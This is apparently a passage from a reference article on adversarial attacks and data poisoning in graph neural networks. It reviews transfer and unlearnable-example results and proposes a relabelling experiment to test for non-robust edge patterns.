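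This measure has a weakness, because it doesn't include the target's accuracy on the clean graph. In the study's general comparison on Cora, a 5% Metattack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 73.5% to 69.7%. If we treat that as the GCN's own attack, a transferred attack that had no effect would score (73.5 − 69.7)/69.7, or about 0.05. On Amazon Photo, a network of products bought together, the same calculation gives about 0.17. The same low rate can therefore mean good transfer on one graph and no transfer on another. Dividing the accuracy lost under the transferred attack by the accuracy lost under the target's own attack would avoid this problem.

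The study also retrained every target model on the altered graph, so it measured whether edges chosen to spoil one GNN's training also spoil another's. The image experiments instead attacked models already trained on clean data. Even strong transfer between GNNs would not show that non-robust features explain adversarial examples in graphs, because most GNNs share a weakness to false neighbours that could also explain the transfer.

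### The nearest experiment to a relabelling test

The strongest evidence for images came from training on adversarial examples relabelled with a shifted target class. A search found no such test on graphs. The closest experiments train GNNs on attacked graphs that keep their original labels.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, attacked the CIFAR-10 training images with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, kept the original labels, and trained a new ResNet-18 on them. Its accuracy on clean images was 6.25%, below the 10% expected from guessing. When they added random noise of the same size instead, accuracy was 90.52%. When they replaced the labels of the attacked images with the classes that the attacked network predicted, accuracy rose to 75.69%.

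The new network's mistakes depended on which classes the attack had targeted. If the attack had pushed pictures of dogs towards "cat", a network trained on them with the label "dog" classified clean pictures of cats as dogs, because it had learned real features of cats under the wrong label. Training with the original labels is therefore the reverse of the relabelling test. If an attack inserts predictive patterns, the new model should do much worse than after random changes, and its errors should depend on the attack's targets in the same way.

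The graph version comes from work on unlearnable examples, which are data that the owner alters before release so that models trained on them fail on clean data. *GraphCloak* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses graph classification, in which a model predicts one label for a whole graph, such as a molecule. One of its baselines changes a graph's edges to raise a GNN's loss, keeps the label, and trains a new model on the altered graphs. The number of edge changes in each graph was limited to a tenth of its number of edges. The table gives the accuracy of GCNs on clean test graphs. MUTAG, ENZYMES and PROTEINS come from biology and chemistry, and the other three datasets are social networks.

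| Dataset | Clean training graphs | Random edge changes | Changes that raise the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 83.3% | 84.2% | 34.2% |
| ENZYMES | 22.5% | 23.6% | 25.6% |
| PROTEINS | 71.5% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| IMDB-BINARY | 78.3% | 73.0% | 72.2% |
| IMDB-MULTI | 57.4% | 54.3% | 53.1% |
| COLLAB | 84.7% | 79.2% | 79.6% |

Outside MUTAG, the attack did about as much harm as random changes. Across the four GNN designs and the other five datasets, accuracy under the attack was never more than about four points lower than under random changes, and in 13 of 20 cases it was higher. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered accuracy by 84 points more than random noise did.

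The apparent exception on MUTAG may have a trivial cause. The dataset has only 188 molecules in two classes. Accuracy was exactly 34.21% in all three runs for both the GCN and GAT. Another design scored exactly 65.79% in all three runs after random changes, and the two figures add up to 100%. These scores would be expected if the models had given every test molecule the same label, the rarer one in the first case and the more common one in the second. A model that had learned real features under the wrong labels would not label every molecule the same way.

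The other datasets give only weak evidence against strong non-robust edge patterns, because Liu and colleagues included the attack as a baseline, not as a test of the 2019 hypothesis. A test would need to confirm that the altered graphs fool an accurate GNN trained on clean data, as the altered images did. It would also need to push all graphs of a class toward the same target class, because changes toward different targets may partly cancel.

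The main methods in this line of work plant artificial patterns that agree with the labels in the training data and are missing from clean graphs. Adding a small subgraph specific to each class lowered a GCN's accuracy on COLLAB from 84.7% to 61.6%. In *Unlearnable Graph*, a short paper by Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023), edge changes that make the labels easier to learn lowered accuracy on COLLAB from 77.33% to 42.47%. *MUGEN* (Liu, Zhao and Liu, 2026) changes node attributes instead of edges so that the classes become easy to separate. One altered dataset then hinders node classification, graph classification and the prediction of missing links.

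These results show that GNNs readily learn planted shortcuts, but not that clean graphs contain fragile patterns of their own. In *GraphCloak*, Liu and colleagues suggest that attribute changes worked better than edge changes on social networks because the node attributes were non-robust, but planted attributes could work better in any dataset.

### A proposed relabelling test for graphs

The design below, which is this reference's own proposal, uses many separate graphs instead of one citation network. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that ordinary adversarial training treats examples as independent, but the examples in a single graph are connected. A false edge in the Cora citation network changes the surroundings of several papers at once, possibly including test papers, while a false edge in one molecule doesn't affect the other molecules.

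1. Choose a dataset with thousands of graphs, preferably in three or more classes, and set some aside for testing.
2. Train a GNN on the clean training graphs. Check that it classifies clean test graphs better than a model that sees only the node attributes, since otherwise the edges contain little to find.
3. Give each training graph the next class in a fixed order as its target. Change a small number of edges, for instance at most 5%, to make the GNN predict the target. Leave the attributes alone.
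4. Label every altered graph with its target class, and record how many of them fool the GNN.
5. Train a new GNN from fresh random weights on the altered graphs only.
6. Test it on the clean test graphs, and score its predictions against both the correct labels and the shifted ones.

As with images, the shifted order prevents leaked robust features from helping the new GNN on clean graphs.

Suppose there are two classes, and 60% of the graphs in class A contain one triangle, compared with 20% in class B. The rest contain none. An attacker can add or remove a triangle by changing one edge. The attack adds a triangle to graphs from class B, which get the label A, and removes it from graphs in class A, which get the label B. A new GNN trained on these graphs that relied only on triangles would be right on 60% of clean graphs in class A and 80% in class B, or 70% on average. Suppose instead that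 the attack adds a kind of edge that never occurs in clean graphs but happens to change the first GNN's prediction. The test graphs would contain no such edges, so the new GNN would have to use the unchanged content, which leads it to the shifted labels.

Three controls would help to interpret the result.

- **Random edges with the target label.** Change the same number of edges at random and use the same shifted labels. The changed edges should join nodes with similar numbers of links to those in the attack. A new GNN should then predict shifted labels.
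- **Random edges typical of the target class.** Add edges between the kinds of nodes that are most often linked in that class, without consulting the GNN. If these edges work as well as the attack, the predictive pattern is a simple one, like the neighbours' vote. In a node-classification version, the equivalent would be random links to nodes of the target class.
- **An attributes-only model.** Edge changes can't affect this model, as Mujkanovic and colleagues note, so it should learn the shifted rule. If it predicts the correct labels instead, something other than the changed edges has given them away. It must not receive attributes computed from the edges, such as a node's number of links.

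| New GNN on clean graphs | Random edges with target label | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct labels | Shifted labels | The attack inserted edge patterns that predict the class |
| Mostly correct labels | Mostly correct labels | The labels or the procedure leak information |
| Shifted labels | Shifted labels | The attack found bugs, or its patterns were too weak to outweigh the unchanged content |
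| No better than guessing on either set of labels | Any | The altered graphs may differ too much from clean ones |

The last outcome is a real possibility. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that adversarial graphs that transferred between models tended to have more edges than the clean ones and seemed to come from a different distribution. Requiring the attack to add and remove equal numbers of edges would reduce this difference.

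A positive result also has a trivial explanation if the changes alter a graph's true class. Changing a bond in a molecule, for example, can produce one that really belongs to the target class, so its new label is correct. The test should therefore begin with generated graphs where a known rule determines the class and the permitted changes can't affect that rule. One could add a fragile pattern that merely correlates with the class, like the triangles, and check that the test detects it. Without this check, a negative result on real graphs could just mean that the test can't detect such patterns.

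If the test succeeded on real graphs, one could repeat step 5 with GNNs that receive only low or only high graph frequencies. Their accuracy on clean graphs would show whether they can learn the inserted patterns from that part of the spectrum alone.
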